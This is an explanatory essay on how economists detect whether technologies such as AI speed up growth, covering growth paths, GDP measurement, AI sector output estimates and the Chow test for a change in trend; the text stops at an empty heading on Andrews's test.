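# Detecting technology-driven acceleration in economic growth data

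## Constant, faster and accelerating growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists credit much of it to technology, which includes know-how as well as machines, and have long argued over whether particular technologies (steam power, electricity, computers and now artificial intelligence) made economies grow faster than before. They usually look for evidence in an aggregate series, which gives one number per year or quarter for a whole country or the world.

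Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts US growth in output per head at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a steady record that spans railways, electrification and computing. Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call constant growth a recent historical anomaly. People who think growth never changes and people who think it always speeds up can therefore both point to real data, and much of their disagreement comes from not saying what they mean by "faster".

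### The series

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" excludes the flour that a baker buys, since the price of the bread already includes it. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes using a price index called a deflator. Macmillan's *Long-Run Economic Growth* explains that this adjustment separates changes in quantity from a rising price level. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked.

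Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* gives the version in growth rates:

output growth = TFP growth + β × capital growth + (1 − β) × labour growth

Here β is the weight on capital. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3%, labour grows by 1%, and β is one third. Capital and labour then account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth, and TFP growth the other 1.3. Economists don't observe TFP directly but calculate it as the remainder, so it includes any error in the other terms.

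Gross world product is the total output of all countries. For most of history nobody recorded it, so researchers multiply rough estimates of population and income per person. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) starts the series in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, in 1990 dollars.

The choice of series matters because GDP growth can rise without any new technology. If a country's hours worked grow by 1% a year and its productivity grows by 2%, its GDP grows by about 3%. Immigration could raise that to 4% by increasing the growth of hours worked.

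### Four paths after a new technology

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. A new technology can be important even if the growth rate stays the same after it arrives. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr put growth in US GDP per head at about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the internal combustion engine. On one view they describe, AI is the latest in a line of technologies that keep living standards rising at that pace. If so, growth would have slowed without it. Measuring a technology's effect therefore requires a comparison with an economy that never had it, and official statistics don't include data on such an economy.

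A level effect is a one-off rise in output after which the growth rate returns to what it was. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while the bulb was spreading, and the extra growth faded once the market was saturated, but output per hour stayed permanently higher.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects a path of this kind. The projected boost to annual TFP growth is 0.01 of a percentage point in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. It peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, then shrinks as firms run out of tasks worth automating. Output is projected to be 1.5% higher by 2035, and 3.7% higher by 2075, than it would have been without AI. Annual growth also stays a little under 0.04 of a point higher indefinitely, so this is not quite a pure level effect.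 This lasting increase arises because the sectors most exposed to AI have faster underlying growth and their share of the economy rises.

The shape of that projection is due in large part to its method. Arnon multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost saving on each task, and then by an adoption curve that flattens out. This calculation produces something close to a level effect for almost any inputs. Arnon notes that the projection omits AI's effect on innovation, which is the main way a technology could permanently raise growth.

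In a growth-rate shift, the economy moves from one constant growth rate to another and stays there. Trammell and Korinek give the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. At first, a growth-rate shift can look identical to a level effect, which is a one-off gain in output. A technology that raises output by a total of 10% over a decade adds about one percentage point to annual growth during that decade, and so does a technology that permanently raises growth by one point. After fifty years, the one-off gain is still 10%, while the permanent shift has made the economy about 65% larger than it would have been.

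Forecasts often fail to distinguish a level effect from a lasting increase in growth. In Wynne and Derr's "more reasonable" scenario, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, which is a level effect of about 3%. They also cite a median estimate from economists at Goldman Sachs of 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. Without a claim about growth after that decade, this is also a level effect, of about 16%.

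Baily and colleagues identify two kinds of technology with longer-lived effects on growth. General-purpose technologies, such as the electric dynamo, spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Other inventions, such as the microscope, make research itself more productive. They find that generative AI has features of both. They add that its contribution to growth will depend on how fast the economy reaches the higher level, and that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to become established.

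Accelerating growth, also called superexponential growth, is growth whose rate keeps rising. Roodman illustrates it with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, the same reinvestment would have doubled output every generation, a constant growth rate. Growth accelerates because output is also reinvested in technology, and everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a factory.

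### Telling the paths apart on a chart

Growth at a constant rate is called exponential growth, and it looks explosive on an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts of money. At 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years, so the last 23 years on the chart always account for about the top half of the curve's height. The line looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. If the chart ended fifty years earlier, the steep rise would also appear fifty years earlier, because the scale creates it.

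A logarithmic scale spaces 1, 10 and 100 evenly, so equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes and the slope of the line is the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, while accelerating growth bends upward. Johansen and Sornette (2001) found this upward bend when they plotted world population from the year 0 to 1970 on a logarithmic scale in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

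Plotting the growth rate itself shows more directly whether growth has changed, but the plot is noisier. A recession that is barely visible on a logarithmic chart can push the growth rate below zero for a year, and swings of that size easily hide a change of half a percentage point in the trend growth rate.

Doubling times are a third option. At a constant rate, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, the "rule of 70". Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, objects to using the rule for any other kind of growth. On one accelerating curve in the paper, output takes 540 years to double from the year 1000, 490 years from 1100 and only 40 from 2000, so a forecast that assumes today's rate will last underestimates growth. Nielsen's wider conclusions about economic history are contested, but this arithmetic is sound.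 It is a stronger objection to forecasting with the rule of 70 than to measuring past doublings, since a long run of ever shorter doublings is good evidence of acceleration. But doublings are rare. A country growing at 3% a year completes about four in a century.

| Path | Logarithmic scale | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Straight line | Flat | Constant |
| Level effect | Steeper for a while, then parallel to the old line | A hump | Shorter for a while, then as before |
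| Growth-rate shift | Straight line with one kink | One step up | One step down |
| Accelerating growth | Bends upward throughout | Keeps rising | Keeps shrinking |

### Hyperbolic growth

Accelerating growth can take many mathematical forms. The form that researchers have most often fitted to very long histories ties the growth rate to the size of the economy. With Y for output and t for time in years:

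(dY/dt)/Y = aY^b

The left-hand side is the growth rate, g. The constant a sets its scale, and when output is 1% larger, g is about b% larger. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is negative, growth slows as the economy expands. If b is positive, growth is hyperbolic.

To solve the equation, start from the fact that g is proportional to Y^b. Since Y grows at the rate g, g must itself grow at the rate b·g, which means that dg/dt = b·g². This looks awkward until one turns the growth rate upside down. The quantity 1/g falls by exactly b every year, however large the economy has become:

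1/g = 1/g₀ − b·t

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Turning it the right way up again gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − b·g₀·t)

and output along the way is

Y(t) = Y₀ · (1 − b·g₀·t)^(−1/b)

The term in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero after 1/(b·g₀) years, when both the growth rate and output become infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this family to world population and, evidently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. Population growth had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and Roodman notes that by 2020 the rate had halved.

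As an example, if g₀ is 3%, about the fifty-year average for US real GDP growth given in a Macmillan textbook, and b is 0.55, Roodman's estimate from twelve thousand years of world output, then b·g₀ is 0.0165. Growth is then 3.6% after 10 years and 4.5% after 20, and the formula diverges after about 61 years. The first doubling of output takes 19 years, the next 13 and the one after that 9. The example pairs a US growth rate with a worldwide b only for illustration.

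The table compares this path with constant growth of 3% and with a single shift from 3% to 4% in year 10. Each cell gives the growth rate at that date, followed by output, indexed to 100 at the start.

| Year | Constant 3% | Shift to 4% in year 10 | Hyperbolic, b = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0%; 100 | 3.0%; 100 | 3.0%; 100 |
| 10 | 3.0%; 135 | 4.0%; 135 | 3.6%; 139 |
| 20 | 3.0%; 182 | 4.0%; 201 | 4.5%; 207 |
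| 30 | 3.0%; 246 | 4.0%; 300 | 5.9%; 346 |
| 40 | 3.0%; 332 | 4.0%; 448 | 8.8%; 711 |
| 50 | 3.0%; 448 | 4.0%; 669 | 17%; 2,378 |

At year 20, the shifted economy and the hyperbolic one differ in size by 3%, about as much output as an ordinary recession destroys. On a logarithmic chart, the hyperbolic path falls less than 4% below a straight line joining its two ends. By year 40, the two economies would be easy to tell apart without a statistical test.

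Real data are also noisy. Saylor Academy's *Economic Growth* warns that year-to-year changes in real GDP are short-run fluctuations that reveal little about long-run growth. Suppose these fluctuations typically push each year's growth two percentage points away from trend, independently of the year before. A ten-year average is then still uncertain by about 0.6 of a point. Growth on the hyperbolic path averages 3.3% in the first decade and 4.0% in the second, against 3.0% and 4.0% with the single shift, and two decades of data cannot distinguish the two. Even constant growth is hard to rule out, because the rise of 0.7 of a point between the two hyperbolic decades is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference between two such averages, which is about 0.9.

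Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Johansen and Sornette treat it as a mathematical idealisation that signals a coming change of regime. Roodman observes that people need time to adopt innovations, and that this delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous.

Ord (2026) makes the point more general in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which studies AI systems that help to build better ones. If a quantity grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Its growth would accelerate for ever but never reach infinity at a finite date, so it would not be hyperbolic, though many readers would call it that. Ord shows that when improvement comes in rounds, each building on the last, the quantity can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards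 zero length fast enough, however much each round improves the quantity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real rounds could become arbitrarily short.

In one sequence Ord sketches, growth is exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates while AI takes over the work, becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and finally plateaus. Someone measuring growth during the transition would see it accelerating, but a little later they would see that it had been a gradual shift to a faster constant rate.

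*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formal test that separates self-sustaining acceleration from a temporary rise. The proportional response of the growth rate to the level of technology, the counterpart of b, must stay above zero in the limit as that level rises indefinitely. The test is strict enough to exclude Ord's 10%, 20%, 30% sequence, where the response falls towards zero even though growth speeds up for ever. Because the test concerns the limit, no finite run of data can show that an economy meets it. Ord likewise concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns observed over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

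### Three questions inside one claim

"This technology is accelerating growth" combines three questions that call for different evidence.

To test whether growth has changed, we compare average growth rates before and after some date. A difference could reflect a one-time change in the level of output, a lasting shift in the growth rate, the early years of an acceleration or, if the period is short, chance.

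Growth is accelerating only if the growth rate keeps rising after the initial change. A single increase in the rate, however large, does not count. Any conclusion about acceleration applies only to the years observed.

An aggregate growth series cannot show on its own whether technology caused an acceleration, because a growing workforce, an investment boom or the rebound from a recession can produce the same change. Steady growth likewise does not show that a technology has no effect, because growth might have slowed without it.

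## What real GDP and productivity record of a new technology

Real GDP can grow steadily while a technology improves very fast, because GDP weights those improvements by how much people spend on the technology. Some of the technology's effects also appear in the statistics late or never. Steady growth is therefore weaker evidence against a large technological effect than it first appears, though how much weaker depends on how growth is calculated.

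### Weighting by spending

Statisticians start with spending on each product in current dollars and divide it by a price index for that product. If spending on haircuts rises by 5% and their price by 3%, the number of haircuts has risen by about 2%. To combine haircuts with laptops, statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of total spending, averaged over the two years. The result is very nearly

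real GDP growth = sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

A product that accounts for 1% of spending and grows by 30% in a year adds 0.3 percentage points to real GDP growth. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculates that real US computer output grew by 60% a year over 1996–98 and contributed 0.6 points to annual GDP growth of 3.8%. This implies that computers accounted for only about 1% of spending.

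How much the product adds in later years depends on its price. Suppose its quantity keeps growing by 30% a year and spending on everything else by 5%. In every row of this table, the economy makes almost fourteen times as much of the product after ten years.

| Annual fall in price | Share of spending after ten years | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 0.87 points |
| 19% | 1.0% | 0.30 points |
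| 40% | 0.05% | 0.02 points |

Demand for a product is elastic when a price cut raises total spending on it, and inelastic when a price cut lowers that spending. As a technology gets cheaper, its weight in GDP therefore grows if demand for it is elastic. If demand is inelastic, its weight shrinks, and the technology eventually adds little to measured growth, however fast it improves.

Measured growth can also depend heavily on which year's prices are used to value output. Until 1996, US statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan shows that this method puts growth in 1998 at 4.5% using 1995 prices, 6.5% using 1990 prices, 18.8% using 1980 prices and 37.4% using 1970 prices. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that, at that year's prices, growth in computer output dominates the total.

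Measuring growth at fixed prices can create a false acceleration. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2002) describes a hypothetical economy that makes 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. If spending is equally divided at the start, growth at first-year prices rises from 5% in the first year to 8.7% after twenty years, because computers, still valued at their old, high price, make up a growing share of the total. If actual spending stays equally divided, growth measured with up-to-date weights remains at about 5%. Anyone who finds accelerating growth in an old or unfamiliar series should first check whether it uses fixed prices.

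The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates US real GDP by chain-weighting, a method it adopted in 1996 and describes in *Estimating Methods* (2023). For each pair of consecutive years, BEA calculates the growth factor once at the first year's prices and once at the second year's, then takes the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). It then multiplies the yearly results together to form a chain. In its guidance for national statisticians, the IMF also prefers annual chaining to a fixed base year.

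### Does GDP track only what technology left alone?

US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) says this seems far too low. In 1960, the equivalent of a smartphone with maps, or of an internet connection, would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have supplied it. Wentworth argues that measured growth is this low because real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised.

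Wentworth's argument uses an example economy with two goods, apples and brass. In the first year people buy three units of each at $1 a unit. Then someone discovers a better way to make brass, its price falls to 10 cents, and people buy fifteen units. Nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Statistical agencies that use fixed prices keep moving the base year forward, so they eventually value past output at the later prices, which give brass little weight. Wentworth concludes that smooth GDP growth is no evidence that technology progresses smoothly, and that real GDP would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI.

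Chain-weighting changes the result. The geometric mean of the two growth factors, 3 and 1.36, is 2.02, so a chained index records growth of 102% in the year of the discovery. If the same change in brass were spread over many years, chained growth would total about 95%. Later falls in the price of brass don't change growth already recorded, because growth between two years depends only on prices in those two years, though agencies do revise past growth when better source data arrive. The claim that a revolution is downgraded in hindsight therefore applies only to series at fixed, recent prices, as does the prediction that a sudden jump would look smooth. Wentworth acknowledges that official US figures are chained but thinks the lesson for long-run growth is much the same.

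The argument is partly right, since equally large improvements in brass production add less to GDP growth each time. If the price of brass falls tenfold again and consumption again rises fivefold, chained growth is 67%. A third round gives 41%. Growth slows because brass falls from half of all spending at the start to 11% after the third round, so GDP growth increasingly depends on apples.

But this happens only because demand for brass is inelastic. If each tenfold price cut raised consumption twentyfold, brass would take a growing share of spending and each round would add more to growth than the last. A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected similarly that people buy a product until one more unit is worth just what it costs them, so over a short period, changes in quantity multiplied by prices measure how much better off they are at the margin. A product that gets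 cheaper then loses weight in GDP only if people have little use for more of it. Wentworth replied that the claim is about what a GDP curve shows, not what it should measure, and limited it to revolutions in which the price falls by a larger factor than consumption rises.

The argument is sound with that limit, but it no longer covers every revolution. Information technology in US business was an exception for decades. Whelan reports that computers and related equipment rose from 22% of spending on business equipment in 1970 to 34% in 1998, even as their prices collapsed. This equipment accounted for 63% of the growth in real equipment investment between 1980 and 1998, so the product that technology had changed most also contributed the most growth to this part of GDP.

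Real GDP has more trouble recording a product that is cheap from the start. Another commenter imagines a pill that adds thirty years of healthy life. If the pill starts out very expensive and its price falls gradually, its sales will add a great deal to GDP, since people will pay almost anything for it. If it goes on sale at a trivial price, it will add almost nothing, and spending on other medical care will fall. Chain-weighting does not solve this problem, because there was never a high price at which to value the first sales.

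### Quality and new products

Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting spending for price changes, so if they overstate a product's price growth by two points, they understate the growth in its quantity by two points. According to BEA, the traditional method of tracking the price of an identical item over time works well for standardised products but less well when quality changes quickly. For computers, statisticians also use hedonic methods, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and count a better machine at the same price as a price cut.

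Price indexes can omit new products for years. US companies introduced mobile phones in 1983, and by the end of 1996 Americans had about 42 million. NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* puts annual spending on the service at about $24 billion. Yet the consumer price index was not due to include mobile service until 1998 or 1999. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, Hausman estimates that the official telecommunications price index rose 1.02% a year from 1988, while an index that included mobile service fell 1.28% a year, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. He later lowered his estimate of the gap to between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

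An error of that size in one industry has little effect on measured total growth. If telecommunications made up 2% of spending, an error of 2.3 percentage points would lower measured growth by about 0.05 percentage points.

Even a large measurement error need not hide an acceleration if the error is steady. If statisticians understate growth by half a percentage point every year, a true rise from 2% to 3% appears as a rise from 1.5% to 2.5%. The error has to grow at the same time to conceal the acceleration. Economists looked for a growing error when productivity growth slowed in the 2000s despite the spread of the internet. According to *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), the error economists found was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and it did not match which countries slowed most.

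### Free services and business inputs

GDP values products at their price, so a free product adds nothing to it directly. Its users still gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose a student replaces a $40-a-month tutor with a free chatbot and learns just as much. Recorded spending on tutoring falls by $40 a month, and GDP recovers only when the money and the tutor's time go to something else. This isn't exactly a mistake in GDP, which measures market production and also leaves out the consumer surplus on bread and tap water. But GDP growth therefore doesn't show how much people have gained from a free service.

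Sales to businesses raise a different problem, because GDP counts only final products, and in standard accounts most AI output is an input to something else, like the flour a baker buys. Say a law firm pays $1 million for AI services and bills its clients $10 million. Only the $10 million enters GDP. Better quality adjustment would not change real GDP. If statisticians decided that the firm was getting sixteen times as much AI for its money, they would raise the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount, and the two would cancel.

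The law firm's use of AI raises real GDP only if the firm handles more cases, does better work that statisticians recognise as better, or frees staff who then produce something elsewhere. Labour productivity can rise sooner, since the firm only has to do the same work in fewer hours. AI that is sold to consumers, exported or counted as investment does enter GDP.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology also have to retrain staff, rewrite software and reorganise work. Much of this spending builds something of lasting value, as a new factory does, but national accounts record little of it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

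Take an economy of 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For five years, four of them stop making products and redesign the way everyone else works. Recorded output drops to 96, so recorded productivity falls by 4%. The workers are still producing 100 units, but four of those units are improvements to work processes, an asset that nobody records. In year six the four return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise output to 102. Recorded productivity jumps by about 6%, while true output rises by only 2%. That 2% is a return on five years of investment, so total factor productivity could show no change at any point if the missing asset were counted as capital.

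Measured productivity growth in this example is wrong only in the first year and the sixth, when the unrecorded investment starts and stops. In between, measured productivity is too low, but its growth rate is correct. Even heavy spending on reorganisation therefore holds down measured growth only while that spending is rising relative to output.

Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives historical examples of productivity gains lagging new technologies. Steam took nearly fifty years to show up in rising US productivity. After the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity growth stayed below 1.5% a year for about 25 years, then doubled for a decade from 1915. The pattern was similar with computers, as 25 years of slow growth preceded a decade of faster growth from 1995.

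Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock-market valuations to measure the missing investment, because investors pay for a firm's know-how and organisation as well as its equipment. After adjusting for the intangible investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they find that US TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in official figures. A gap of that size, spread over forty years, would add a little under 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. For AI, they estimate the output missing from the 2017 figures at perhaps 0.55%. The method would overstate the missing investment if the stock market were overvalued.

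The J-curve also makes weak productivity growth hard to interpret, because such growth would occur both in the early years of an important technology and with a technology that never has much effect. Separate evidence that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation would favour the first explanation.

### How fast is the AI sector growing?

Korinek and McKelvey measure the output of AI itself. They start with estimates of how much electricity US data centres use for AI. They use the power consumption of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the hourly price of renting one. This puts US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The physical quantity of computing grew faster than spending, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

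They then adjust for quality. They assume that about half the computing goes to inference (running finished models to answer requests) and half to research and training. For inference, they group models by performance on standard tests and track the lowest price in each group on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by about 97% a year. But each year models also used 2.2 times as many tokens to answer test questions as the year before, so the effective price fell by 94% a year, a factor of about 16.

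Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year, and its quality-adjusted output grew about 39-fold. The training figure uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year, which gives roughly ninefold growth in output. The combined output of inference and training grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

They also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats the data centres and laboratories as a separate economy. It consists of the AI services this economy sells and the models it builds for future use, minus the electricity and labour it imports. In current dollars, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, about the revenue of US passenger airlines. After quality adjustment, it grew by over 2,500% a year and reached $31 trillion (in 2023 dollars) in 2025, about as much as the entire US economy produces.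 The $31 trillion has no useful meaning as an amount of money, because a chained-dollar total is not what the output would have cost at base-year prices, as Whelan warns, and because nobody would have bought so much AI at 2023 prices.

Multiplying AI's share of US GDP by its growth rate no longer gives a reliable estimate of its contribution to US growth, because AI prices change so much within a single year. AI GDP was about 0.35% of US GDP in 2024. Its growth in 2025 would add about nine percentage points to US growth at 2024 prices, but less than one at 2025 prices. Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound of two points for 2024 and four for 2025, assuming that every improvement in AI passes straight through into final products. They do not believe this has happened, and say that errors in measuring AI are not yet large enough to have much effect on headline GDP.

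### Are better test scores worth more?

The 94% fall in price is a valid measure of economic output only if models with the same test scores are equally useful, and they may not be. A cheap model can match an older one on a test and still do worse at a customer's actual work. Tracking the cheapest model in each group also overstates the savings of customers who stay with a more expensive one. And many people use powerful models for simple tasks, where extra capability is worth little to them.

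The growth figure is sensitive to the assumed fall in price. If the true fall was 50% a year, inference output grew about fivefold annually instead of 39-fold. That is still extremely fast for any industry, so the finding of rapid growth is much more robust than the exact percentage.

Spending is a second indication of value. Estimated spending more than doubled each year even though prices fell steeply, so demand for AI looks elastic, unlike the demand for brass in Wentworth's example. A sector with elastic demand makes up a larger share of GDP as its prices fall. But the spending is estimated from electricity use and chip rental prices, not from customers' payments, and half of the computing goes to research and training. The estimates therefore reflect what AI companies and their investors are willing to spend, which may turn out to be more than users will pay.

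Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually become more visible in GDP than semiconductors or the internet were. Better chips mostly helped people do their work, so the size of the activities they supported limited the gains. AI could replace the labour itself. Its price would then depend less on last year's models and more on the wages of people who do the same job. The price might therefore fall more slowly, and growth in AI capacity would add more to measured output. This forecast depends on AI replacing labour across much of the economy. If people remain essential to most work, AI's effect on GDP will be limited, as the effect of chips was.

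### Choosing a series

Whelan recommends measuring a technology's relative size in the economy by its share of spending in current dollars. The contributions that BEA publishes are the right measure of how much it adds to growth. Subtracting one chained series from another gives wrong answers. For example, it makes computers appear to have added 1.7 percentage points to annual growth in 1996–98, nearly three times the true figure.

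None of these series gives early warning. In *Measuring AI's economic impact*, Coyle (2025) calls GDP growth at best a lagging indicator of structural change and suggests also tracking energy use, labour market shifts, data use and how people spend their time.

| Question | Suitable series | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Is the economy growing faster? | Chained real GDP | It also rises when people work more hours |
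| Do people produce more per hour? | Labour productivity | It also rises when firms buy more equipment |
| Does the economy get more from the same labour and capital? | TFP | Unrecorded investment distorts it in both directions |
| How much of its resources does the economy devote to the technology? | Share of spending in current dollars | It can stay flat while quantities soar |
| How much growth comes from producing the technology? | Published contributions to growth | They leave out gains in the industries that use it |
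| How fast is the technology's own output growing? | Quality-adjusted output of the sector | Test performance may not match economic value |
| What do users gain from free services? | Estimates of consumer surplus | They depend on what people say or show they would pay |
| Is the way people work changing already? | Adoption, energy and time-use data | Heavy use need not mean higher output |

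## Testing a national series for a change in trend

A test for a change in growth starts from a null hypothesis, which is the path the series would follow if nothing had changed. The analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of getting data at least this unusual if the null were true. A 5% test rejects the null when the p-value is below 5%, so its false alarm rate should also be 5%. Economists usually use constant percentage growth as the null, but some researchers have recently disputed that choice.

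### Constant percentages or constant amounts?

The best-known evidence for a constant growth rate comes from Charles Jones's *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). Jones fitted a constant growth rate to US GDP per head from 1880 to 1929 and extended the line to 1987. Despite the Great Depression and a world war, the line ended only about 5% above actual GDP per head. Growth had averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

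Averages over long periods can hide changes that offset each other. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports U.S. growth of 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970, and describes the constant trend as only an approximation.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) propose a different null hypothesis in *Is Growth Additive?*, that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after sixty. On this view, the slowdown in US productivity growth needs no special explanation.

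The table shows how much depends on the null. Both economies start at 100 and grow by 2 in the first year.

| Year | Constant 2% growth: output; gain that year | Constant gain of 2: output; growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100; 2.0 | 100; 2.0% |
| 35 | 200; 4.0 | 170; 1.2% |
| 70 | 400; 8.0 | 240; 0.8% |

Suppose growth stays at 2% a year for 35 years while a new technology spreads. An analyst who expected a constant growth rate would correctly see no change. One who expected the economy to grow by the same amount each year would, also correctly, see growth 0.8 percentage points higher than expected and yearly gains twice as large as at the start.

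To compare the two nulls, Callum Jones and colleagues repeatedly forecast US TFP ten years ahead, estimating the trend each time using only the data up to that date. The additive model's mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model. They initially gave the additive model a 10% probability, which rose to nearly 100% by the end of the data in 2022. They repeated the exercise for 23 countries from 1950. In their table, the additive model has the lower forecast error in every country except Greece, but they name Ireland as the exception in the text, so there may be a labelling error.

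The international evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. Much of Western Europe and Japan grew fast after the war by adopting methods already in use in the United States, and slowed as they caught up. Their percentage growth would have fallen whatever happened at the technological frontier. The reported tests also cannot reject models that curve upwards less strongly than the exponential one.

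Additive growth also allows for periods when the economy speeds up. In the US data, the yearly gain in TFP more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. If growth rose at that time and then gradually declined, that would be compatible with Charles Jones's finding that average growth was similar before and after 1929.

The claim also applies only to TFP, so it does not imply constant gains in output per hour. When TFP rises, firms invest in more capital per worker, which raises output per hour further. If capital's weight is one third, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. As TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour goes from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2, so the gains get bigger even though percentage growth falls.

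Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, examined GDP per head in 18 rich countries. They estimated the rate r at which each country's yearly gains grew, where r = 0 means linear growth. With data for 1960–2013, they chose r = 0 for 11 of the 18 countries, including the United States. With data ending in 2007, before the financial crisis, they chose it for only 4, and the best-fitting r for the United States was 0.74%, between linear growth and the roughly 2% that exponential growth would require. They concluded that the evidence was not clear-cut. Because the result depends so much on one recession at the end of the data, it is a poor basis for choosing a null hypothesis.

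The choice of null matters less over short periods. After ten years, growth that started at 2% would have fallen to 1.7% under the additive null, a difference that ordinary fluctuations easily hide. Over fifty years, the choice can change the test's result. An analyst should state the null before looking at the result and, for long periods, report the result under both nulls. The rest of this section uses constant percentage growth as the null unless stated otherwise, because most published tests do.

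### A known date: the Chow test

The simplest test applies when the analyst knows the date on which growth might have changed. Gregory Chow proposed it in 1960, and Zivot (2003) sets out the steps in *Lectures on Structural Change*.

1. Calculate one average growth rate for the whole period. Square each year's distance from it and add up the squares. Call the total S.
2. Do the same for the years up to the date, using their own average, to get S₀.
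3. Do the same for the later years to get S₁.
4. Compare the improvement in fit with the variation that remains:

F = [(S − S₀ − S₁) / k] / [(S₀ + S₁) / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters that may change. If only the average may change, k is one. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether the fit improves by more than chance would produce.

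Suppose growth is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2% in the five years before a technology arrives, and 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3% in the five years after. The average rises from 2% to 3%. S is 6.5, while S₀ and S₁ are 2 each, so F is 2.5 divided by 0.5, or 5. With so few years, a 5% test requires F above 5.3, so it does not reject the null even though average growth has risen by half.

Quarterly growth often depends partly on the quarter before, so analysts usually fit

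gₜ = α + ρ·gₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where g is growth, ρ measures how much of last quarter's growth carries over and ε is noise. Average growth is then α/(1 − ρ), which can change if either parameter does, so k becomes 2. Ignoring this carry-over makes the data look more informative than they are and raises the false alarm rate.

The Chow test also assumes that the noise is equally large before and after the date and, more importantly, that the analyst chose the date independently of the data. Someone who sees growth pick up on a chart and then tests that year has already searched for the most favourable date. A wrong date also weakens the test. In an artificial series of 200 observations with a large jump in the middle, Zivot got an F statistic of 377 at the true date, but only 13 and 11 at dates a quarter of the way from either end. The test works best for an event with a recorded date, such as a change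 in the law. Technologies seldom have such a date, because firms adopt them over many years.

### An unknown date: Andrews's search test

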